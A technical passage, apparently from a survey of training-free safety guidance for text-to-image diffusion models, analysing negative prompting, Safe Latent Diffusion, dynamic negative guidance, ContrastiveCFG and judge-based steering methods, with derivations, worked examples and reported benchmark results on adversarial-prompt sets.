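| Rejection sampling | 100% | 48.4 |
| Guidance, weight 2 | 97.2% | 48.8 |
| Guidance, weight 5 | 100% | 58.2 |
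| Guidance, weight 15 | 100% | 93.1 |

Guidance with weights of 5 and 15 satisfies the constraint as well as rejection sampling does, but its images are much further from the real ones as measured by FID, which is nearly twice as high at a weight of 15. FID is an imperfect substitute for the distance to $p_{\text{safe}}$ because it compares samples with real images instead of the model's own safe output. On a brightness constraint, for example, guidance with a weight of 2 had a lower FID than rejection sampling (39.2 against 42.4), although rejection sampling is exact by construction.

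These guarantees are relative to a set of safe images that a program or a person has to define. If the set is defined by the nudity detector NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6, then $h$ is the probability that the finished image will pass NudeNet, and exact conditioning samples from the images that pass. Safety can also be scored by degree. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) describes a target that multiplies the probability of each image by one minus its probability of showing the unwanted concept, so an image with a 40% chance of being unsafe keeps 60% of its weight. The correction has the same form as before, with $h$ now the expected value of this multiplier. But the target no longer excludes doubtful images, so even an exact sampler cannot guarantee that its output is in the safe set.

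Mistakes by the judge matter most where the model is most often unsafe. Suppose the judge is a detector that passes every safe image and catches 95% of the unsafe ones. If 10% of a model's images are unsafe, exact conditioning on passing the detector leaves 0.6% of the output unsafe. If 90% are unsafe, it leaves 31%, because the detector misses more unsafe images and there are fewer safe ones.

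## Negative prompting, Safe Latent Diffusion and dynamic negative guidance

The exact correction has a direction, which points away from unsafe images, and a weight, which is the odds that the final image will be unsafe. A text-to-image model can roughly approximate the direction without extra training, because a prompt can describe the unwanted content. At each step, the sampler runs the network with that prompt and moves the sample away from the resulting prediction. Negative prompting, Safe Latent Diffusion and dynamic negative guidance all do this, and differ mainly in how they choose the weight.

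The guidance direction is also only approximate. For the prompt "a woman on a beach", exact conditioning compares noisy images of nude women on beaches with noisy images of women on beaches, whereas the text-based methods compare noisy images of nudity in general with noisy images in general. Most pictures of nudity show people, so moving away from nudity in general also moves the image away from people, and the woman may disappear.

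### Two forms of negative prompting

Text-to-image models handle negation badly. According to *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, a request for a 19th-century gentleman "without a mustache" almost always produces a man with one. Image generators therefore offer a second text box for a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain.

Let $u$ be the unwanted content and $s(x_t, u)$ the network's score with $u$ as the prompt. The simplest form of negative prompting reverses the sign in classifier-free guidance:

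$$\tilde{s}(x_t) = s(x_t) - w\left[s(x_t,u) - s(x_t)\right],$$

with a constant weight $w$. The bracket estimates the gradient of $\log p_t(u \mid x_t)$, so at each noise level $\tilde{s}$ is the score of $p_t(x)/p_t(u \mid x)^w$.

Most software uses another form, which puts the negative prompt where classifier-free guidance has the empty prompt:

$$\tilde{s}(x_t) = s(x_t,u) + \lambda\left[s(x_t,c) - s(x_t,u)\right].$$

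Adding and subtracting the unconditional score shows how the two forms are related:

$$\tilde{s}(x_t) = s(x_t) + \lambda\left[s(x_t,c) - s(x_t)\right] - (\lambda-1)\left[s(x_t,u) - s(x_t)\right].$$

This is ordinary guidance towards the prompt plus the sign-flipped term with $w = \lambda - 1$. The density at each noise level is $p_t(x)\,p_t(c \mid x)^{\lambda}/p_t(u \mid x)^{\lambda-1}$. Users cannot set the negative weight separately because it depends on $\lambda$. The weight is 6.5 at $\lambda = 7.5$, a common value for Stable Diffusion, and 0 at $\lambda = 1$, where the negative prompt has no effect.

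Both densities divide by the probability that an image is unwanted, so they may not be valid distributions. If a classifier is perfect, that probability is zero for every safe finished image. The quotient is then infinite on the images the sampler should produce, and it cannot be normalized.

At higher noise levels the probability is rarely zero, but most of the quotient's mass can still be in the wrong place. In the two-outcome example from the previous section, the finished image is $+1$ (safe) or $-1$ (unsafe). With $w = 1$, the quotient is a sum of three Gaussian bumps centred at $-\alpha_t$, $\alpha_t$ and $3\alpha_t$. The bump at $3\alpha_t$ is the distribution of a noised image with value $+3$, but no such image exists. At $\bar\alpha = 0.5$ this bump holds 99.6% of the quotient's total mass, and that total grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

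The push itself is $2.83\,(1-q)$ at this noise level, where $q$ is the probability of an unsafe ending. The exact push is $2.83\,q$.

| Noisy sample $x$ | $q$ | Exact push | Push with constant weight 1 | Predicted clean image with constant weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 0.970 | 2.74 | 0.09 | $-0.88$ |
| $-1$ | 0.653 | 1.85 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| $0$ | 0.100 | 0.28 | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| $+1$ | 0.0065 | 0.02 | 2.81 | 2.97 |

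With the exact push, the predicted clean image is $+1$ in every row. Negative prompting pushes hardest where the sample is already safe, and at $x = +1$ its push is about 150 times too strong. At $x = -2$, where an unsafe ending is almost certain, its push is about a thirtieth of what exact conditioning requires. A constant weight is right only where it equals the odds $q/(1-q)$, which is at $q = 0.5$ for $w = 1$ and at $q = 0.87$ for $w = 6.5$.

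Negative prompting fails less severely on real images than in this example. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* shows it failing completely on one-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians, but warns against assuming that it fails as badly in high dimensions, where it has proved useful. *ContrastiveCFG* (Chang, Lee et al., 2026) still shows similar problems in Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. In some, the negative prompt "strawberries" removed every red fruit, and in others negative prompting weakened objects that the user had asked for, such as a tree and a traveller.

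### When the prompt and the negative prompt agree

The common form has another weakness, which adversarial prompts exploit. If a prompt leads the network to the same prediction as the negative prompt, the difference $s(x_t,c) - s(x_t,u)$ is zero and only $s(x_t,u)$, the score for the unwanted content, remains. The prompt pulls towards that content with weight $\lambda$ and the negative prompt pushes away from it with weight $\lambda - 1$, so a net pull of weight one towards it remains.

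In *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) call this guidance collapse. They measured the distance between the two noise predictions during sampling. For adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the distance was below 1.0 with probability 0.39, compared with 0.10 for harmless prompts.

Their first remedy, unconditional anchoring, starts from the prediction for the empty prompt:

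$$\tilde{s}(x_t) = s(x_t) + \lambda\left[s(x_t,c) - s(x_t,u)\right].$$

Earlier work had used this formula to combine several prompts. It differs from the common form only in raising the negative weight from $\lambda-1$ to $\lambda$, which makes the positive and negative prompt terms cancel when their predictions agree. The sampler then ignores the prompt and draws from the model's general distribution over images. This is much safer than drawing from the unwanted content, but it is not $p_{\text{safe}}$ for that prompt. The user gets an unrelated image, and the formula doesn't prevent that image from being unsafe.

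The second remedy deliberately causes the collapse by adjusting the noisy image before each denoising step so that the two predictions become more alike. The adjustment includes a factor $e^{-\delta^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the predictions and $\sigma$ is a chosen width. Jain and colleagues use $\sigma = 1$ for nudity, which makes the factor 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The adjustment therefore removes most of the influence of suspicious prompts without weakening prompts far from the unwanted concept.

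TraSCE, which combines the two remedies, works well against known attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On three versions of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, Jain and colleagues report attack success rates of 18% to 35% for ordinary negative prompting and 1% to 2% for TraSCE. The rate falls from 44.4% to 16.6% on MMA-Diffusion and from 94.8% to 50.0% on violent Ring-A-Bell prompts. TraSCE also reduces the Ring-A-Bell rates of FLUX.1-dev from over 80% to between 3% and 9%. Many of these adversarial prompts are mostly random words, and TraSCE can produce less coherent pictures for them than other methods do, which is expected when the sampler stops following the prompt.

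### The rule of Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, tried to limit the push to the prompts, and the parts of each image, that need it. They describe the unwanted content with a fixed list of 20 terms that begins with "hate" and ends with "cruelty". Let $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_u$ be the noise predictions for the empty prompt, the user's prompt and this list. The noise prediction is a multiple of the score, so guidance formulas look the same for both. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) uses

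$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \lambda\left[\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma\right], \qquad \gamma = \mu \odot (\epsilon_u - \epsilon_\varnothing) + m\,\nu .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each element of the latent has its own weight $\mu_i$. This weight depends on the difference $\Delta_i$ between the elements of $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_u$:

$$\mu_i = \begin{cases} \min(1,\; a\,|\Delta_i|) & \text{if } \Delta_i < \kappa, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

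The threshold $\kappa$ determines which elements SLD pushes, and the scale $a$ determines how quickly the weight rises to its cap of 1. The original paper prints "max" where this formula has "min", but its text describes clipping the factor and states that a larger scale only sets more values to 1. Later papers use "min".

The last term is momentum. The sampler keeps a running average of past pushes, updated by $\nu \leftarrow b\,\nu + (1-b)\,\gamma$, and adds $m$ times this average to the current push. If the push stays in one direction, momentum eventually multiplies it by $1/(1-m)$, which is 2 for $m = 0.5$. During a warm-up period of a few steps, $\gamma$ has no effect on the image, but momentum already builds up.

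Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings for runs of about 50 steps. They tested each setting on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts written by real users, and generated ten images per prompt. The last column gives the share of images that at least one of two detectors, Q16 and NudeNet, classified as inappropriate.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale $a$ | Threshold $\kappa$ | Momentum $m$ | Averaging $b$ | Inappropriate |
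|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | – | – | – | – | – | 39% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% |

Negative prompting reached 18%, slightly better than the medium setting and worse than the two stronger ones. The Q16 detector flags many harmless images, and Schramowski and colleagues assume that most of the remaining 9% are false positives. In their examples, the weak setting removes superficial blood splatters but may leave nudity in oil paintings. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the two stronger settings add progressively more cloth, until it looks like a dress.

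Another of their experiments shows that the result of guidance depends on the unguided model. They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries with prompts such as "japanese body". Without guidance, 35% of all images showed nudity, as did more than 75% of those for Japan. SLD reduced these shares to about 9% and 12%. The countries with the most nudity before guidance still tended to have the most afterwards (rank correlation 0.52). Exact conditioning would have brought every country to zero, because the correction it adds grows until an unsafe final image is impossible.

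### Does the weight move the wrong way?

Kim and colleagues object that SLD's weight is proportional to the distance between the prediction for the prompt and the prediction for the unsafe text. A large distance suggests that the image is safe, so the guidance would be strongest where it is least needed. Yu and Moon (2025) make the same objection in *SP-Guard* and add that the cap of 1 leaves too little guidance for very unsafe prompts.

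The formula partly supports them. The factor $a\,|\Delta_i|$ does grow with the difference, and it vanishes when the two predictions agree. But the scale is so large that the factor reaches its cap almost immediately. With the medium setting, the weight of an element is as follows:

| Difference $\Delta_i$ | Weight $\mu_i$ |
|---|---|
| Below $-0.001$ | 1 |
| Between $-0.001$ and $0.001$ | 1,000 times the size of $\Delta_i$ |
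| Between $0.001$ and $0.01$ | 1 |
| $0.01$ or more | 0 |

In practice, SLD's weight acts almost like an on-off switch, because it rises with the difference over only a tiny range before reaching its cap. A latent for a 512-by-512 image in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 elements. Even when the distance between the whole predictions is only 1.0, which Jain and colleagues saw mostly with adversarial prompts, the typical difference per element is 0.008, eight times the value at which the weight reaches its cap.

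The switch is also flawed because it depends on the sign of the difference as well as its size. A large positive difference turns the push off, as intended, but an equally large negative one leaves it fully on. Suppose the differences are Gaussian with mean zero. At a typical size of 0.008, the medium setting pushes about 90% of the elements. At ten times that size, when the prompt is much less related to the unsafe text, it still pushes about 55%. The total weight therefore moves in the right direction over most of the range, but it falls by less than half, whereas the exact weight in the two-outcome example falls by a factor of almost 300.

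The maximum setting hardly ever switches off, since few elements differ by more than 1.0. If every weight is 1 and there is no momentum, SLD's formula becomes $\epsilon_\varnothing + \lambda(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$, which is negative prompting with unconditional anchoring. This is consistent with Schramowski and colleagues' observation that the maximum setting often changes images about as much as negative prompting does, and with Yu and Moon's maps of the weights, in which the maximum setting covers the entire image.

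The cap matters less than Yu and Moon suggest, because the guidance scale $\lambda$ multiplies the push and momentum can double it. At $\lambda = 7.5$, the largest sustained weight is about 15, which is the exact weight for a 94% chance of an unsafe ending. At higher probabilities, the exact weight rises without limit, while SLD's sustained weight stays at or below about 15.

### Safe Latent Diffusion against adversarial prompts

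SLD does much worse on prompts designed to evade safeguards than on I2P. Kim and colleagues found that it lowered the attack success rate from the unguided model's 0.797 to 0.481 on Ring-A-Bell, from 0.809 to 0.629 on UnlearnDiff, and from 0.962 to 0.881 on MMA-Diffusion. They attribute the small gain on MMA-Diffusion to its prompts, which contain no explicit reference to nudity for a text-based method to remove.

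Whether SLD improves on plain negative prompting is unclear. Yu and Moon averaged results from four detectors on Ring-A-Bell and found that 72.7% of images were unsafe with negative prompting and 33.8% with SLD's maximum setting. Jain and colleagues used only NudeNet and found the reverse, with 18% to 35% unsafe for negative prompting and 23% to 42% for the maximum setting. The wording of the negative prompt may explain part of this difference. Jain and colleagues used eight terms, all about nudity, which give a more specific direction than a general list of harms. For violence, they used only "violence, blood", and negative prompting left 94.8% of the images unsafe, compared with 40.4% for SLD's maximum setting.

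Yu and Moon's method, SP-Guard, keeps SLD's direction but first tries to measure how dangerous each prompt is. During the first 10 of 50 steps, it computes the cosine similarity between the direction in which the prompt moves the image, $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing$, and the corresponding direction for each unsafe concept. For the remaining steps, it multiplies the push by the average similarity to the closest concept. A mask restricts the push to the 10% of elements that the unsafe text affects most. The weight increases with danger, but it isn't an estimate of $q$. SP-Guard left fewer unsafe images than SLD's maximum setting on Ring-A-Bell (25.5% against 33.8%) but more on MMA-Diffusion (48.6% against 41.9%).

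### Dynamic negative guidance

Using the exact weight requires $q$ at every sampling step. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* describes how to estimate $q$ from quantities that the sampler already computes. The target at each noise level is $p_t(x)\,(1 - q(x,t))$, whereas negative prompting targets $p_t(x)/q(x,t)^w$. Since $1-q$ lies between 0 and 1, the product has a finite integral and can be normalized to a density. The exact correction is the gradient of $\log(1-q)$, so the weight on the push away from the unwanted content is the odds $q/(1-q)$. The method multiplies this weight by a constant $\lambda_0$, so it is exact only for $\lambda_0 = 1$ and the true $q$.

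The estimate of $q$ comes from comparing two forecasts. When a stochastic sampler takes a step, both the ordinary prediction and the prediction for the unwanted content imply a mean for the next state, $m$ and $m_u$. The step actually taken lands somewhere near them. If it lands closer to $m_u$, the unwanted content has become more likely, and if it lands closer to $m$, less likely. Both forecasts are Gaussian with the same variance $v$, so Bayes' rule gives

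$$\log q_{t-1} = \log q_t - \frac{1}{2v}\left(\lVert x_{t-1} - m_u\rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1} - m\rVert^2\right).$$

The calculation starts from the overall share of unwanted images and needs no extra runs of the network. It adds up evidence along the whole path, but if both predictions are exact, the result depends only on the current noisy image. This is because the same forward noising process applies to unwanted images and to all others, so its contribution cancels. The rule divides by $v$, so it requires a sampler that injects noise.

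In practice the two kinds of evidence are very uneven. The ordinary model can denoise any image reasonably well, while a model that knows only cats makes large errors on a truck. Steps that speak against the unwanted content therefore lower the estimate a lot, and steps that speak for it raise the estimate only slightly. The method compensates with three adjustments:

$$\hat q_{t-1} = \operatorname{clamp}\!\left(\hat q_t \exp\!\left[-\frac{\tau}{2v}\left(\lVert x_{t-1} - m_u\rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1} - m\rVert^2\right) + \frac{\delta}{2v}\right]\right).$$

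The temperature $\tau$, usually about 0.2, weakens the evidence. At 0.2, steps that should together reduce the probability by a factor of 1,000 reduce it by a factor of 4. The offset $\delta$ raises the estimated probability a little at each step, so the estimate climbs when the two predictions are nearly the same. The clamps keep the estimate between a minimum and a maximum, which stops the weight from becoming infinite.

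None of these adjustments follows from Bayes' rule, and even the starting probability is tuned. The CIFAR-10 experiments start from 1%, although each class makes up 10% of the data. The constant $\lambda_0$ is about 5, so the initial weight is about 0.05 instead of the exact 0.11. With these settings, $\hat q$ is a useful signal of danger, but the guarantee of exact conditioning no longer applies.

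### Tests of dynamic negative guidance

In one dimension, where the true $q$ is available, dynamic negative guidance with that $q$ and $\lambda_0 = 1$ reproduced a Gaussian mixture with its forbidden part removed, as the theory predicts. A separate check of the tracking rule used 100,000 unguided samples, divided into those that ended in the forbidden part and those that did not. In both groups, the average estimate stayed close to the true probability throughout sampling.

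The CIFAR-10 experiment removed one class at a time from an unconditional model, using a second network trained only on the forbidden class to supply the guidance direction. A classifier then sorted the generated images, and the paper reports the KL divergence between their mix of classes and the ideal one, which has none of the forbidden class and equal shares of the other nine. This comes closer than most experiments on safety guidance to testing for $p_{\text{safe}}$, because the score gets worse if a method favours some permitted classes over others. However, the score doesn't measure proportions within a class.

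When the settings were strict enough to leave few forbidden images, dynamic negative guidance did better than negative prompting and SLD on all four classes tested, in both KL divergence and FID. The comparison was reasonably fair to SLD, because its settings were tuned for the best results in this strict range. But Chang and colleagues repeated the task on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and found that dynamic negative guidance did not thoroughly remove the unwanted classes.

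The evidence from text-to-image models is limited. The original test used Stable Diffusion 2 with five prompts, none about unsafe content, that tend to produce an object without naming it, such as a description of a British breakfast that leads to an egg. Each prompt had one related negative prompt ("egg, sausage") and one unrelated ("the view of a skyline"), and measurements were averaged over 32 images. With the unrelated text, dynamic negative guidance switched off and left the images nearly unchanged, while negative prompting altered them. The test did not use a detector to check whether the egg was gone, and the settings differed from prompt to prompt.

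In the Stable Diffusion version, the ratio that the sampler tracks is also not necessarily a probability. On CIFAR-10, the forbidden class is part of what the model generates, so Bayes' rule gives a real probability. The Stable Diffusion version compares the user's prompt with the negative prompt, and images that fit the negative prompt may not fit the user's prompt. For example, not every picture of eggs is a picture of a breakfast. The ratio can therefore exceed 1 unless it is clamped.

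### A contrastive weight

ContrastiveCFG avoids estimating $q$ altogether. It sets the weight from the distance $\delta = \lVert\epsilon_\varnothing - \epsilon_u\rVert$ between the unconditional prediction and the prediction for the unwanted content. Chang and colleagues start from a contrastive loss, of the kind that trains a classifier to tell two sources apart. The loss is low when a noise prediction looks as if it came from the unconditional model and high when it looks as if it came from the unwanted concept. One gradient step on this loss, starting from $\epsilon_\varnothing$, gives

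$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing - \frac{2\omega}{1 + e^{\tau\delta^2}}\,(\epsilon_u - \epsilon_\varnothing),$$

where $\omega$ sets the overall strength and $\tau$ how quickly the weight declines with distance. The weight equals $\omega$ when the two predictions agree and falls to zero as they separate.

In the two-outcome example, with $\omega = \tau = 1$, the push is 0.75 at $x=-1$, 0.19 at $x=0$ and 0.11 at $x=+1$. It decreases as $x$ increases, as do the exact pushes of 1.85, 0.28 and 0.02, and the excessive push on safe samples is mostly gone. At $x=-2$, however, the push is only 0.09, no better than with a constant weight, while exact conditioning requires 2.74. The difference between the predictions shrinks as the unwanted content becomes dominant, and a bounded weight cannot compensate for this.

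Chang and colleagues tested ContrastiveCFG on 100 pairs of similar classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, the sampler had to produce one class, such as a malamute, and avoid the other, such as a Siberian husky. All the methods avoided the unwanted class in at least 98.8% of the images. They differed much more in how often a classifier recognised the wanted class: 49.6% of the time with negative prompting, 77.9% with SLD, 83.1% with dynamic negative guidance and 91.0% with ContrastiveCFG. With text prompts, ContrastiveCFG and SLD scored almost the same when a vision-language model judged how well images fitted the prompt while leaving out the unwanted content. ContrastiveCFG scored 0.778 and SLD 0.770 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while on the larger SDXL model ContrastiveCFG scored 0.812 and SLD 0.813.

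The two methods also differ in how they handle overlap between wanted and unwanted content. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with points in three clusters, two entirely blue and one a mixture of blue and red. With "red" as the unwanted class, negative prompting shifted the pure blue clusters. Dynamic negative guidance left them in place but also kept blue points in the mixed cluster, which Chang and colleagues count as a failure because that region still matches the unwanted description. Yet keeping those points is correct if the aim is to remove red points and preserve the original proportions of blue ones. Clearing the whole cluster is correct only if the safe set excludes everything that resembles red. Chang and colleagues know of no closed-form distribution that their ContrastiveCFG sampler follows, so it is unclear which of these aims the method serves.

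## Steering by a safety score on text or on the predicted image

Negative prompting steers sampling using what the image model has learned about a list of words. A separate scoring model, such as a nudity detector, may recognise unsafe images more reliably, but ordinary scoring models work on finished images, and images are still noisy during sampling. Several methods therefore apply the scoring model to the predicted clean image and use the gradient of its score to steer sampling. They need no classifier trained on noisy images, and a developer can redefine "unsafe" by changing the scoring model.

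### Scoring the average image

Suppose $g(x_0)$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that a finished image is safe. The safe probability $h$ of a noisy sample is the average of this score over all the images the sample could still become. Judge-based methods reverse the order. They average the images first and then score the result:

$$\nabla_x \log \mathbb{E}\left[g(x_0) \mid x_t\right] \;\approx\; \nabla_x \log g\left(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]\right).$$

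The left side is the exact correction, but it requires a score for every possible ending, while the right side requires only one score. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) call guidance with the right side Safe Data Guidance and use it as a baseline in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

In the two-outcome example, where finished images are $+1$ (safe) or $-1$ (unsafe), the average image at $x=-1$ is about $-0.31$. A hard judge that classifies every negative number as unsafe assigns this average zero probability of being safe and provides no gradient. But the true probability of an unsafe ending is 0.65, and the exact push is 1.85.

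A smooth judge can fail too. The judge $g(x_0) = 1/(1+e^{-10x_0})$ is almost perfect on the two real images, with an error of 0.00005 on each, but not on their average:

| Noisy sample $x$ | Average image | True unsafe probability | Judge's unsafe probability for the average image | Exact push | Push from this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | $-0.94$ | 0.970 | 0.9999 | 2.74 | 1.67 |
| $-1$ | $-0.31$ | 0.653 | 0.955 | 1.85 | 12.2 |
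| $0$ | $0.80$ | 0.100 | 0.0003 | 0.28 | 0.002 |

The push is nearly seven times too strong at $x=-1$ and less than a hundredth of the required strength at $x=0$, so no single guidance weight can correct both. The linear judge $g(x_0) = (1+x_0)/2$, however, gives the exact push everywhere. The error comes from how the judge's score curves between the possible images, so even a judge that is accurate on real images can produce it.

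Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, a method for steering samples towards a high reward, derives the error in general. For any reward $r$, the gradient of the expected reward is a covariance over the possible clean images:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t] = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[x_0,\, r(x_0) \mid x_t\right].$$

Scoring the average image gives the same formula with $r$ replaced by its linear approximation at that average. The error is therefore zero for a linear reward, and for a smooth reward it vanishes late in sampling, when the possible images are nearly identical. A hard judge is not smooth. Its output for the average image becomes correct late in sampling, but its gradient remains zero.

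Na and colleagues bound the difference between the two scores by $L$ times the average distance of the possible images from their mean, where $L$ is the judge's steepest slope. The bound shrinks as sampling proceeds but can be uninformative early on. For the smooth judge above at $x=-1$, it is 2.3, although two probabilities can differ by at most 1. It also covers only the error in the score, not the error in the gradient that guidance uses.

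Experiments confirm that the approximation is worst early in sampling. In a two-dimensional test with a known answer, Kim found that the gradient from the average image aligned less with the true gradient as noise increased. On Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium, a guided step at high noise raised an image-preference score less than half as much as one at low noise. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) describes such scores as essentially random at high noise levels, even in simple two-dimensional settings.

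*Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Averaged over 100 prompts, its judges gave clearly higher unsafe scores to early predictions from unsafe prompts than to those from safe ones. Both findings can be true, because a judge may tell two groups of prompts apart on average and still give a poor gradient for an individual sample.

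Better approximations account for the spread of possible images. Didi and colleagues discuss methods that represent the possible images by a Gaussian centred on the predicted clean image, and note that these methods lose the guarantee of the $h$-transform. In the two-outcome example at $x=-1$, using a Gaussian with the correct variance and a hard judge gives a safe probability of 0.37 (the true value is 0.35) and a push of 1.50. But random draws from a Gaussian around a blurred photograph do not look like photographs, so a real detector would still receive unfamiliar inputs.

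Sampling several finished images from the current state avoids giving the scorer unfamiliar inputs but takes a lot of compute. Takakura and colleagues also avoid the bias from the logarithm by following the gradient of the expected reward rather than of its logarithm. With a reward of 1 for safe images and 0 for unsafe ones, this gives $\nabla h$, which is the exact correction multiplied by $h$. In a state from which only 3.8% of runs would end safely, this gradient is 26 times weaker than the exact correction.

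### Safe Text embedding Guidance

Na and colleagues' own method, Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), uses the judge's gradient to change the prompt instead of the image. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding $c$, the array of numbers that the denoising network receives as its instructions. STG edits this array during sampling:

1. The network predicts the clean image from the noisy one and the current embedding.
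2. A judge scores the prediction. For nudity, $g$ is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidences in the exposed body parts it detects. For violence, it is minus the similarity, according to the image-text model CLIP, between the image and the words "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror".
3. If the unsafe score $-g$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, STG differentiates $g$ back through the judge, the image decoder and the denoising network to the embedding.
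4. STG replaces $c$ with $c + \rho\nabla_c g$, where $\rho$ sets the strength, and the sampler denoises with the new embedding. The change carries over to later steps.

With typical settings, STG can update the prompt at steps 5 to 45 of 50. If NudeNet detects nothing in a blurred early prediction, STG does not change the prompt. The implementation normalizes the gradient, so the size of an update does not reflect how likely the final image is to be unsafe.

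Na and colleagues prove a theorem about the effect of this update on the score. It assumes that the expected safety score $g_t(x,c) = \mathbb{E}[g(x_0) \mid x_t = x, c]$ is available exactly, and that the densities are smooth enough for a first-order expansion in $\rho$:

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid c + \rho\nabla_c g_t) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid c) + \rho\,\nabla_x\left[\nabla_c g_t \cdot \nabla_c \log p_t(x \mid c)\right] + O(\rho^2).$$

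The bracket is large when a change of embedding that improves safety would also make the current noisy image more probable. Na and colleagues interpret the exponential of $\rho$ times the bracket as a safe probability, because its logarithm appears where $\log h$ does in the exact formula. But the theorem doesn't show that the two are equal, and the exponential can exceed 1. The theorem also doesn't establish anything about the distribution of finished images.

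The sampler also computes something slightly different from the theorem's left side. Since $\nabla_c g_t$ depends on $x$, differentiating the bracket produces two terms. STG holds the new embedding fixed when it calls the network, so it includes only the term containing the derivative of $\nabla_c \log p_t$. Both terms are proportional to $\rho$, so reducing $\rho$ does not make the omitted term negligible compared with the guidance.

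STG does have a practical advantage over pushing the image directly. Every step is one that the network would take for some embedding, even if no real prompt has that embedding. This may explain its robustness in a two-dimensional test, where the finished "images" came from a Gaussian centred on $(1,0)$ and safety decreased with distance from $(1,2)$. Na and colleagues replaced the true safety function with another that ranked points in the same order but fell off differently. Safe Data Guidance then produced clearly biased samples, while STG was less affected. (Safe Data Guidance is not exact even with the true function. Its push is too strong by a factor of $1+\sigma_t^2$, which is at most 2 when $\alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2=1$.)

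On Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, NudeNet flagged 92% of images without protection, 24% with Safe Latent Diffusion and between 8% and 21% with STG, depending on its settings. NudeNet both guided and graded these STG images, so part of the gain may come from nudity that NudeNet overlooks. The violence tests avoid this problem, because CLIP provided the guidance and GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, graded the results. They used 250 Ring-A-Bell prompts. GPT-4o judged the following shares unsafe, with STG at the strictest threshold reported for each model:

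| Model | Without STG | With STG |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 89% | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 88% | 32% |
| SDXL | 96% | 23% |
| PixArt-α | 92% | 24% |
| LCM (4 steps) | 98% | 20% |

The question put to GPT-4o, whether an image might be offensive or cause anxiety, was broad. Differentiating through the whole network also increased the time to generate four images from 16 seconds to between 24 and 51 seconds, and raised memory use from 8 gigabytes to 45, or to 23 with half-precision arithmetic.

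### Correcting the image directly

Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, leave the prompt alone and correct the predicted clean image $\hat{x}_0$. Their safe-for-work sampler measures harm with $p_h$, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of a phrase such as "violence and nudity". If this similarity reaches a threshold $\eta$, the sampler replaces the prediction with

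$$\tilde{x}_0 = \hat{x}_0 - \gamma\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\log p_h(\hat{x}_0),$$

and then takes an ordinary DDIM step. Below the threshold it does nothing. The experiments use $\eta=0.23$ and $\gamma=75$, which Carvajal Reyes and colleagues chose by examining images.

The cosine similarity used as $p_h$ is not a probability, and taking its logarithm gives the push the wrong weight. The gradient of $\log p_h$ is the gradient of the similarity divided by the similarity. As the similarity rises from 0.23 to 0.30, this division weakens the push by about a quarter, whereas the exact weight would grow.

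The sampler also differentiates with respect to the predicted image instead of the noisy one. This saves memory because the calculation does not pass through the denoising network, but it ignores how strongly the prediction responds to changes in the noisy sample. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues draw on a guarantee from earlier work that corrected samples stay close to the kind of noisy images the model was trained on. That guarantee covers realism, not safety, and it assumes a perfect autoencoder and clean images that lie on a linear subspace.

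Carvajal Reyes and colleagues tested the sampler on Stable Diffusion with I2P prompts tagged as sexual, violent or harassing. NudeNet, at a threshold of 0.2, found nudity in 15.9% of the unguided images and 5.3% of those from the best version of the sampler, compared with 4.0% for the fine-tuning method ESD. The share of images flagged by the Q16 classifier fell much less, from 30.8% to between 26.6% and 27.9% for two versions of the sampler. A third version, which used the list of concepts from Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, raised the share to 35.9%. They suggest that this list covers only sexual content and that lower-quality images may look more disturbing.

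Modular energy steering, the method of Tan and colleagues, compares unsafe with harmless content instead of measuring similarity to unsafe content alone. In one version, CLIP compares the predicted image with 17 nudity-related terms and with 100 everyday categories such as "apple" and "bed". In the other, the vision-language model InternVL2-8B classifies whether the image contains revealing nudity or sexual content. Both versions produce a logit $\ell$, the log-odds that the image is unsafe, which corresponds to the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$.

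The stated derivation subtracts a constant multiple of $\nabla\log p$, which leads to the same problematic quotient of densities as negative prompting. The algorithm actually does something better. It subtracts $\nabla\ell$ with a strength proportional to $p$, and

$$\nabla\log(1-p) = -p\,\nabla\ell .$$

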